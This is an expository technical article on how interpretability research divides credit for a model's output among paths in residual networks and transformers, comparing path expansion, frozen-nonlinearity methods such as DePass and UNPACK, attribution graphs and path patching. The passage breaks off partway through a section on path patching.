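# Allocating credit across compositional paths in residual networks

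## Residual networks, their paths and the problem of dividing credit

A residual network is a neural network whose blocks add to their input instead of replacing it. Given a vector x, a block outputs x + f(x), where f is the function the block has learned. The design became popular in image recognition. It is also used in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

The input x to such a block can go through f or around it along the skip connection, which carries x forward unchanged. A network with many blocks therefore has an enormous number of paths from input to output. To explain a particular output, we would like to know how much of it came through each path. This question would have one answer if every block were linear, but real blocks are nonlinear and the paths affect one another, so researchers have proposed at least five ways to divide the credit.

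### The residual stream

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then modifies the vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, while the MLP block is a small neural network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the vector at their position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

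Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components, which are the parts that read from it and write to it. The stream does no processing itself. Each component reads through a linear projection and writes by adding a vector, so what it writes stays available to every later component unless one in between cancels it.

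Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the same numbers, so each head can count as a separate component.

A standard residual stream adds every component's output with a fixed coefficient of one (*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, 2026), but some recent models no longer keep a single sum. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash run four parallel streams with learned mappings between them, and *GHC* (2026) describes a simpler variant that several other large models have adopted. In these newer designs, learned weights, which can depend on the input, scale what passes from block to block. These networks still have paths, but work on dividing credit has mostly assumed a single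 stream.

### Counting the paths

Two residual blocks in a row compute

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

The input can skip both blocks, pass through only f₁ or only f₂, or pass through f₁ and then f₂. That makes four paths, and each further block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ.

A transformer layer offers more choice. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, describe a path through the attention parts of a network as a choice, at each layer, of one head or none. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each layer therefore has 13 options for attention and two for the MLP block (through or around), which makes 26 combinations. Over 12 layers, that gives 26¹² paths, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Most paths are long because each layer has 12 ways to use a head and only one way to skip. About 38 percent of the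 attention routes use a head in all 12 layers.

Even this figure is too low. It leaves out token positions, although a head can bring in information from any earlier position. It also treats a head as having one input when it has three: the queries and keys, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the values, which determine what it copies from them.

In the expression for two blocks, credit is hard to divide because f₂ receives x and f₁(x) already added together. Unless f₂ is linear, f₂(x + f₁(x)) does not generally equal f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)). Two of the four paths pass through f₂, and its output alone does not show how much each contributed.

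### What deleting layers showed

The view of a residual network as a collection of paths comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed it in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to explain why removing a layer from a trained residual network hardly hurts it. They trained a network of 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Accuracy barely changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image, which lowered it modestly. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

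They explain this in terms of paths. At the level of layers, VGG has a single path, and deleting a layer breaks it. Deleting one of 54 residual blocks breaks the half of the paths that run through it and leaves the other 2⁵³ intact.

Deleting more blocks made the error rise smoothly, and so did swapping pairs of blocks. The error of an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are combined by voting, rises in the same way as models are removed. Deleting ten blocks left one path in 1,024 and raised the error from about 6 percent to around 20 percent.

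Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the training gradient comes through paths of each length. The gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, while paths of middling length are by far the most numerous. Multiplying the gradient per path by the number of paths at each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. To check this, they retrained the network with only 23 blocks active in each training batch, which excluded long paths. It did as well as the full network (5.96 percent error against 6.10). Dong and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about attention mathematically. They proved that without skip connections and MLP blocks, the outputs at all positions become identical extremely fast as layers are added, and inferred that attention networks with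 skip connections rely heavily on short paths.

Veit and colleagues concluded from their deletions that the paths do not strongly depend on one another. If that were strictly true, we could divide credit by measuring each path alone and adding up the results. But their experiments do not establish strict independence. Deleting a block removes half the paths together, so none of the deletions isolated one path's effect on an output. Accuracy is also a coarse measure that can stay the same while the scores behind it change.

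Language models can tolerate the loss of some layers, but less well on harder tasks. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one of 21 of the 31 testable layers in LLaMA-2-7B raises perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by less than 0.5. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and code generation. The positions of these layers differed between models. The most relevant finding for dividing credit is that the effects of removing layers do not simply add. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that when several layers are removed together, the change in the logits differs by 50 to 70 percent from the sum of the changes caused by removing the same layers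 separately.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Crediting a path with part of an output means comparing that output with what would have happened under a different input, called the reference input or baseline. The baseline might be a black image or the same sentence with different names. Patching applies this comparison to activations inside the network. The researcher runs the model on both inputs, replaces an activation in one run (or only the part that one path carries) with its value from the other run, and records the effect on the output.

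The vocabulary for the results comes from causal statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference between treating and not treating, with aspirin use free to respond. For the direct effect, treat the patient but hold aspirin at the level they would take without the drug. For the indirect effect, withhold the drug and give them the aspirin they would have taken with it. Write x for the actual value, x* for the reference value, and Z for the mediator, the intermediate variable (here aspirin) that passes the effect on. Then

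- total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a case where they don't, in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at zero. The indirect effect is also zero, assuming aspirin does nothing by itself. The treated patient still recovers, and the whole recovery is due to interaction, the part of a joint effect not accounted for by the sum of the separate effects.

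Much of Pearl's paper is about estimation, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Neural networks avoid this problem because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observe in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a researcher knows a network's complete causal model, down to individual parameters, and can intervene on it as often as they like. At least in a small network, one could compute every quantity that anyone has proposed. The disagreement over paths is therefore mainly about which of these quantities should count as credit, rather than about missing data.

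McGrath and colleagues apply the definitions to the components of a language model. A component's total effect is the change in the output from replacing what the component writes and letting everything after it respond. Its direct effect is the change from making the same replacement while holding every other component at its original value. Papers define "direct effect" differently, which matters when comparing them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) excludes only routes through other attention heads, so its "direct effect" of a head includes the head's effect through later MLP blocks.

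A set of shares has completeness if the shares sum exactly to the difference in output between the actual and the reference input. Pearl's example of the patient shows that direct and indirect effects, taken as shares, can have a sum far from that difference.

### Direct logit attribution and the IOI task

A common test case in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues used sentences like this to study how GPT-2 small does the task, and traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The mean difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right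 name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Direct logit attribution is a quick way of finding out which components produce that difference. A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector u that the unembedding matrix holds for that token. The final stream is a sum, so the dot product splits into a sum too:

logit(Alice) − logit(Bob) = (u_Alice − u_Bob) · (embedding + head outputs + MLP outputs)

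Projecting one head's output onto the direction u_Alice − u_Bob gives that head's share. This method is still commonly used. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for instance, splits each head's share by source position to measure how much different parts of the prompt add to the next token's score.

However, the model rescales the stream before unembedding it (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on all the components together. McGrath and colleagues hold the scaling factor at its value in the actual run. The logits are then exactly linear in the component outputs, and a component's share matches, apart from the sign, the direct effect of setting its output to zero. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) drops the rescaling from its score and warns of a bias affecting heads in early layers. Wang and colleagues also left it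 out, after finding that more elaborate corrections gave similar results.

A more serious limitation is that direct logit attribution covers only the last step of a path. A head in layer 2 may matter mostly because a head in layer 9 uses its output, in which case the early head's own projection onto the answer is a side effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls interpretations of such projections illusory and criticizes many studies for still relying on them.

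### A network with four paths

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a network that takes two inputs, a and b, and computes d = a + b − ab. A component c multiplies the inputs, and the output d adds a and b directly and subtracts c. This amounts to a single residual block in which the skip connection carries a + b and the function f is −ab. The network has four paths: a → d, b → d, a → c → d and b → c → d.

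Take a = b = 1, with zero as the reference for both inputs.

| Inputs at their actual value | Skip connection (a + b) | Through c (−ab) | Output d |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The output is 1 and the reference output is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide. Patching a to zero leaves the output at 1, and so does patching b alone, but patching both takes the output to zero. Total effects measured from the full run therefore give each input zero credit, even though the two together account for the whole output. This happens because patching a removes the +1 that travels along a → d but also switches off the product, which was subtracting 1.

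The direct paths a → d and b → d each contribute +1 whatever the other paths carry, and this is undisputed. They sum to 2, but the output is 1 because −1 comes through c. The only dispute is over where to assign this −1. Direct logit attribution would assign it to c and trace it no further, but c contributes nothing unless both a and b reach it.

Assigning the −1 in full to both a → c → d and b → c → d gives shares that sum to 0, and assigning it to neither gives shares that sum to 2. Completeness rules out both answers but doesn't determine how to split the −1, since −0.9 and −0.1 satisfy it as well as −0.5 and −0.5 do. An even split also requires assuming that a and b should be treated identically because they play identical roles. One could also deny that the −1 can be attributed to individual paths at all.

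Researchers have taken five positions:

- Expand the network algebraically into a sum and read each path's credit off its own term, which in this example leaves −ab as one term that two paths share.
- Patch a single path and take the change in the output as its effect, which, starting from the run on the actual input, charges −1 to each of the two paths through c.
- Average each path's effect over every combination of the other paths with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, which charges −1/2 to each.
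- Accumulate the product of derivatives along each path while the input moves from the reference to its actual value, which also gives −1/2 each here, though on other networks the result can differ from the Shapley value.
- Refuse to divide the −1, and report it as an interaction between a and b.

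## Expanding the network into a sum of paths

The most direct way to divide credit is to multiply out the network's equations into a sum with one term for each path. The attribution is then complete, because the terms add up to the network's output, and the method needs no reference input or intervention. The terms also contain weights that are the same for every input, so we can use them to learn something about how the model handles text we haven't run through it.

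Elhage and colleagues worked out this expansion for transformers that have attention heads but no MLP blocks, ignoring biases and layer normalisation.

### One layer of attention

We can separate where a head attends from what it copies. Its attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to the positions, and it multiplies what it takes from them by a fixed matrix.

Write e(s) for the embedding of the token at position s, A_h(q, s) for the weight that head h gives to position s when it writes to position q, OV_h for the head's fixed matrix, and U for the unembedding matrix. A one-layer model computes

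logits(q) = U · [ e(q) + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(q, s) · OV_h · e(s) ]

and multiplying out the bracket gives

logits(q) = U · e(q) + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(q, s) · U · OV_h · e(s).

The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head and one source position. For each head, the product of the embedding, OV_h and the unembedding is a table showing how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries.

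Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head's attention pattern depends on the source token and the current token, while its effect on the logits depends on the source token and the predicted token. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is the strongest argument for reading credit from the algebra, because the terms explain behaviour that would otherwise look arbitrary.

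### Two layers and virtual heads

In a two-layer model, each head g in the second layer reads the embedding x₀ plus everything the first layer wrote. If we take the attention patterns as given, g is a linear function of what it reads, so

g(x₀ + Σ_h h(x₀)) = g(x₀) + Σ_h g(h(x₀)).

The logits are then

U · [ x₀ + Σ_h h(x₀) + Σ_g g(x₀) + Σ_g Σ_h g(h(x₀)) ].

With 12 heads in each layer, this makes 169 terms: one direct term, 24 terms for single heads, and 144 for pairs.

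Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one more head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, and its fixed matrix is the product OV_g · OV_h. Two heads that each attend one token back combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. This may be why the researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Virtual heads could also attend to something like "the subject of the previous clause". A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, but 9,504 virtual heads made from two heads and 380,160 made from three.

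The pair terms also help with a weakness of direct logit attribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes heads and MLP blocks that clear information from the stream once later layers no longer use it. It gives prompts where this makes direct logit attribution misleading, because the component that wrote the information gets credit for a contribution that never reaches the output. If an attention head does the clearing, the path expansion also contains a term for the virtual head formed by the writing component and the clearing head, and this term cancels the writing component's direct term.

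### Measuring the terms

Even if each virtual head has little effect, thousands of them could matter together. Computing every term separately would be very slow, so in 2021 Elhage and colleagues devised a procedure that measures all paths of a given length at once:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save what each head computes, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the output. Record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.
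3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save what each head computes now, but add to the stream what it computed in the previous run. In that run the heads saw nothing except the embeddings, so the output now contains the direct path and the single-head terms. Record the loss.
4. Repeat. Each further run lets in paths with one more head.

The difference between successive losses is the marginal effect of paths of that length. In the two-layer model the researchers studied, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly, and most of the single heads' contribution came from the second layer. They left virtual heads out of their analysis of that model, but warned that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

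These loss reductions do not exactly measure path credit. Loss is not a linear function of the logits, and the procedure always adds short paths before long ones, so a long path gets credit only for reducing the loss further once the short paths are included. Every run also uses the original attention patterns, so a head still benefits from attending to the right positions even when the components that determined those positions contribute nothing.

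### Where the sum stops being exact

A full transformer also has MLP blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. It is tempting to go on expanding regardless. For a layer with attention a and an MLP block m, the output is

x + a(x) + m(x + a(x)),

and one might split the last part into m(x) + m(a(x)), so that every path again has its own term. But a nonlinear m does not split this way, any more than the second of two residual blocks does.

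In the network d = a + b − ab, c contributes nothing when it receives only one of the inputs, so the two separate terms add up to 0 and leave out the entire −1.

The stream is still a sum, and we can still draw the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of each component. This lets us change what one path carries without changing what the others carry. But the branches meet inside nonlinear functions, so the output is not the sum of separate branches.

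One repair is to write the missing part down as a term of its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, define a "compensation component" as the difference

Cps(x) = m(x + a(x)) − m(x) − m(a(x)).

For GPT-2 small, the expansion splits each layer into 29 terms. One is the unchanged residual stream, and 12 are the outputs of the attention heads. The MLP block provides 13 more, one for its response to the stream alone and 12 for its response to each head's output alone. The last three are two compensation terms and a term for the biases. Together, the 29 terms sum exactly to the layer's output.

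However, the match is exact because the compensation terms are defined as whatever was missing, so it puts no limit on their size. When Chen, Yang and colleagues trace paths, they draw connections only between the other 26 terms, so the compensation terms stay in the sum but belong to no path. In the small network, the compensation terms would account for the entire −1, and both paths through c would get zero.

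The paper reports that removing the paths it identifies for a skill, such as repeating a sequence seen earlier, stops the model from producing its original token in almost all samples, whereas removing 500 random paths has far less effect. This is good evidence that the paths matter, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the decomposition has the advantage of letting us ablate one path without affecting anything outside it. A compensation term depends on both inputs it reconciles. If we delete a → c → d from the small network and leave the compensation term at −1, the output stays at 1. If we instead stop a from reaching c, the product disappears and the output rises to 2.

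A Taylor series would not determine how to divide the credit either. Expanding −ab around zero gives no first-order terms and a single second-order term, −ab, which again depends on both inputs.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The other fix keeps the expansion and removes the nonlinearity. We run the model once, record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the response of the MLP neurons, and then treat these as constants. The network is then linear for that input, and its output is again a sum with one term for each path.

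Elhage and colleagues introduced this for attention by imagining two runs of the model. The first determines where each head attends, and the second reuses those patterns, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The scaling factor in normalisation must also be frozen, as in direct logit attribution. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) argues that this shared factor makes otherwise independent parts of the stream interfere with each other. A component that writes a large vector shrinks the contribution of all the others, but when the factor is frozen, the component gets no credit or blame for that effect.

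In the small network, the only nonlinear part is the product ab. Freezing b at its observed value of 1 turns the product into 1 × a, which is linear in a. Freezing a instead makes the product linear in b.

| Treatment of the product | a → d | b → d | a → c → d | b → c → d | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate terms and a remainder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| b frozen | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
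| a frozen | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Both frozen versions are complete, but they assign the −1 to different paths, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer one version over the other. Swapping a and b reverses the shares without changing the function.

The choice also affects what one might infer from the shares about removing a or b. With b frozen, the two paths from a sum to 0, and removing a leaves the output at 1, as that sum suggests. The paths from b sum to 1, but removing b also leaves the output at 1, not at 0 as that sum suggests.

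An attention head also multiplies, since its output is its attention pattern times the values it copies. Researchers conventionally freeze the pattern, which treats it like b in the small network and gives it no credit. This choice is less arbitrary here than in the small network, because selecting which positions to read from and copying information from them are different functions.

### A forward version: DePass

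Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, carry the frozen decomposition forward through the network. They begin by splitting the stream at some layer into parts that add up to it. There might be one part for each input token, one for each head, or one for each direction of interest. Each part then moves through the remaining layers separately:

- Normalisation multiplies every part by the factor recorded in the original run.
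- Attention moves every part according to the recorded pattern and the head's fixed matrix.
- In an MLP block, each neuron writes what it wrote originally, and the method divides this output among the parts.

After every layer, the parts add up exactly to the original stream. After the last layer, projecting each part onto the predicted token's unembedding vector gives scores that add up to that token's logit.

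The last of these rules does not follow from the algebra alone. A neuron responds to the sum of the parts' contributions, and the frozen network doesn't determine how to divide that response among them. DePass uses a softmax, so a part that contributed z to the neuron's input gets a share proportional to exp(z). This keeps every share positive, but it also gives a share to parts that contributed nothing, since exp(0) is 1. Taken literally, the formula even gives later tokens some of the credit for neurons at earlier positions, which those tokens cannot influence.

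The shares also depend on how finely we divide the input. In one of the paper's examples, the fragments "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27 when treated separately, while the whole word scores 6.38. Hong and colleagues point out that a word's score is not simply the sum of its fragments' scores, though it would be if the expansion were linear throughout.

They justify the softmax empirically. On a set of factual prompts given to Llama-2-7b-chat, they masked the tenth of tokens that each rule ranked highest. The probability of the right answer fell by 80.8 percent with the softmax and by 59.4 percent with division in proportion to each part's contribution. They describe the softmax rule as heuristic in origin. The comparison supports it as a way of finding important tokens, but a rule can rank tokens well and still give them shares of the wrong size.

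### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids dividing the output of ordinary neurons by replacing the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the largest substitute for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

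To study a particular prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and add error terms to correct the substitute network's errors. The modified network then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. It may still compute them differently, so the researchers also perturb features and check whether the original model responds as the graph implies.

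The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = (activation of s) × w(s → t),

where w(s → t) is a sum over all the routes from s to t that run through attention heads and skip connections and pass through no other feature. Each step along a route contributes either the identity, when it follows the skip connection, or an attention weight times the head's OV matrix. This is the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues again, packed into a single edge. The edges coming into a feature add up to its input before the feature's threshold applies.

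Longer influences run through several features. To add them up, we can divide each edge by the total input to the node it enters, so that it becomes a fraction of that node's activity, and put these fractions in a matrix N. Multiplying N by itself gives the total for two-step paths between every pair of nodes, N³ gives three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

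where I is the identity matrix. The series stops by itself because the graph has no cycles. A single matrix inverse therefore replaces a list of paths too long to write out.

The inverse gives one total for each pair of nodes, summed over all the paths between them. In the small network with b frozen, the entry from a to d is 1 − 1 = 0, so a looks irrelevant even though two of its paths contribute 1 and −1. Using the absolute value of each edge is safer for deciding which nodes to keep, but the totals then measure how involved a node is and no longer add up to the output.

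Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so some simplification is unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score for each node from a normalised matrix of edges and keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the logits. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

### What chose the pattern

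The main objection to all these methods is that they freeze patterns and give no credit to whatever chose them. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

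Elhage and colleagues had already explained the mechanism in their two-layer models. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the stream, so the position of "Sally" now carries the information "preceded by Aunt". A head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, attends from the final "Aunt" to positions carrying this information and so copies "Sally". In the expansion of the logits, the credit goes to the path from "Sally" through the induction head. The first-layer head gets no credit for supplying the information, although the induction head would have attended elsewhere without it.

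Their remedy is a second expansion. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

score(q, s) = x(q)ᵀ · QK · x(s),

where QK is another fixed matrix of the head. Both vectors come from the stream, and both are sums, so the score splits into terms as well. For a second-layer head with 12 heads below it, there are 13 × 13 = 169 terms, each pairing one path into the query with one path into the key. In the model they examined, a large key-side term from the previous-token head revealed the induction mechanism. They first reported that this was the only significant composition between heads. After finding a bug in the code behind one diagram, they added that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

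In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to attribution graphs by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For "Aunt Sally", they found that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the computation of those heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

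The number of attention routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer to break the routes into single steps. But this makes attribution through the MLP blocks nonlinear. Their method also explains attention scores but not attention patterns. A head's attention to one position depends on the scores of all the others, and they have no automatic way to find which competing scores mattered.

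A deeper difficulty is that the two expansions use different units. One divides logits and the other divides attention scores, with a softmax in between. To assign the previous-token head a third of the credit for "Sally", for example, we need a way to convert between the two units.

### UNPACK and its equal branches

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, supply such a rate. Their algorithm, UNPACK, starts from the observation that attention heads and MLP blocks have a similar form. Both hold a set of entries (source positions for a head, neurons for an MLP block), compute a score for each entry, and write a weighted sum of the entries' values. UNPACK runs the model once, fixes the weights at what they were, and passes credit backward:

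1. Each component gets its direct contribution to the target logit, as in direct logit attribution.
2. The component divides its credit among its entries, according to how far each one pushed in the direction of the target. Deeper in the network, the direction is that of the output actually written by the later component through which the credit arrived.
3. Each entry passes its credit to the earlier components that built it. A neuron divides it in proportion to what each component added to the neuron's input.
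4. An attention head has three inputs, so it sends one third of each entry's credit along the query branch, one third along the key branch and one third along the value branch. Within a branch, the division is again proportional.
5. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

Unlike a frozen pattern, the query and key branches give credit to the components that told a head where to look. On the IOI task, Wang and colleagues had found that one group of heads steers the heads that copy the name to the output, and does so through their queries. UNPACK ranks heads from this steering group first, at the median, in the query branch of the copying heads and only tenth in the key branch. A method that merely scored components could not draw this distinction. (The paper also tests UNPACK against ablations and control prompts.)

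Proportional division produces extreme shares when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose three components add 2, 0 and −1 to a neuron's input, for a total of 1. They would get 200, 0 and −100 percent of the neuron's credit. Over many layers, such factors multiply until a few paths have scores far larger than the logit being explained. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values, so here it divides by 2.4 instead of 1.

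| Rule | Adds 2 | Adds 0 | Adds −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 200% | 0% | −100% | 100% |
| DePass (softmax) | 84% | 11% | 4% | 100% |
| UNPACK (with its floor) | 83% | 0% | −42% | 42% |

Without the floor, UNPACK ranked input tokens no better than chance on 15 test prompts, while any setting from 0.2 to 2 worked about equally well. But the floor removes more than half of this neuron's credit in one step, so UNPACK is not complete wherever there is much cancellation. The three rules start from the same frozen network but disagree even about the sign of the last component's share, so the algebra alone does not determine how to allocate credit.

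Chen, Plaat and van Stein argue that their scores have a definite meaning because the scores follow from two assumptions, the additive stream and the shared form of heads and MLP blocks. Neither assumption implies that each branch should have a weight of one third, and the paper offers no separate argument for these weights. In the appendices, they vary the floor and the rule for dividing credit among entries, but not the branch weights.

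Most of its experiments couldn't detect a bad choice. The interaction scores it compares with ablations are computed before any credit moves. The check against the IOI circuit mainly ranks components within one branch, and multiplying everything in a branch by the same number doesn't change their order. Of the main tests, only the one on input tokens depends much on how the branches compare.

The softmax in an attention head breaks the symmetry between the query, key and value. If the query is zero, every position gets the same score, so the head attends to all of them equally and still passes on an average of their values. If the head simply multiplied the three, setting any one of them to zero would remove the whole output, and it would be reasonable to give them equal credit.

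If a head has the same score, say 2, at every position, its queries and keys make no difference, since any other constant would produce the same pattern. UNPACK still sends them two thirds of the credit. The backward recursion divides credit according to the raw scores, so a component that raises every score by the same amount gets credit without changing the pattern. Elsewhere, the paper avoids this problem by using only the variation in scores across positions to measure how strongly one component influences a head's attention.

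Splitting the credit into equal thirds is therefore a convention, and probably a poor one for heads that spread their attention widely. A principled rule would let the weights vary with how much the query and key changed the pattern, as Shapley shares do. An equal split is sensible for the product ab in the small network because its two factors are interchangeable, and it gives each path through c a credit of −1/2.

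## Changing what one path carries

We can intervene on a path by changing what it carries and comparing the network's new output with the old one. The larger the difference between the outputs, the more the path matters. Unlike UNPACK and DePass, this method doesn't require a rule for dividing a nonlinear component's output.

This approach can let attention patterns change, so it also gives credit to the components that determine where a head attends. If a head in layer 7 influences where a head in layer 9 attends, changing what the first head sends to the second head's query changes the second head's attention pattern and therefore the logits. However, every result depends on the reference input.

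The technique is called path patching. *APP* (2025) lists it among the most widely used ways of finding circuits, the groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Four runs of the model

Wang and colleagues devised path patching for the IOI task. Ordinary patching gives a head's total effect, but they wanted to know whether the head acts on the logits itself or through some later head. They therefore specify a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of some later heads. Their reference input is a sentence built in the same way but with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and nothing indicates which should come next. The method takes four runs:

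1. Run the model on the reference sentence and save every activation.
2. Run it on the actual sentence and save every activation.
3. Run it on the actual sentence again. Replace the sender's output with its value from run 1, and hold every other head's output at its value from run 2. Recompute the MLP blocks and the normalisation. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the actual sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

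The change in logit difference between run 2 and run 4 is the effect of the path from sender to receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They then worked backward from the output. With the final stream as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), which copy the right name, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally work against the right answer. Next, the researchers made the queries of the copying heads the receiver and found the steering group, four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four together, the copying heads attended more to the repeated name, which is the wrong one. With the values of these four heads as receiver, they found another four, which attend from the second occurrence of the repeated name to the first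 or to the token just after the first.

Because run 3 recomputes the MLP blocks, a head's "direct" effect covers many routes. Three MLP blocks follow a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which makes 2³ = 8 routes. For a head in layer 0 there are 2¹² = 4,096. Wang and colleagues chose to study only attention heads, but removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, although removing any one of them did little harm.

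Other studies handle MLP blocks differently. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats them as steps in the path. It patches what MLP 10 sends straight to the logits without changing what MLP 10 sends to layer 11, and separately patches the route from the attention heads of layer 10 through MLP 10 to the logits. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) study a model that ranks search results. They describe the same four runs, but in the third they freeze everything except the sender and the receiver. Their direct effects therefore exclude routes through MLP blocks, and the two versions of the four-run method could rank the heads of one model differently.

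Descriptions of ordinary patching also conflict. Lu and colleagues write that it captures only indirect effects, while Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, write that it measures direct effects. It captures both direct and indirect effects if later components are not held fixed.

### One copy of the input for each path

The four runs isolate the connection between a sender and a receiver. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of complete paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two residual blocks, f₀ and f₁:

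G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The output of f₀ goes both to f₁ and straight to the output, so replacing it changes two paths at once. To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make a copy of every part of the network that feeds more than one place, and repeat this until each path starts from its own copy of the input:

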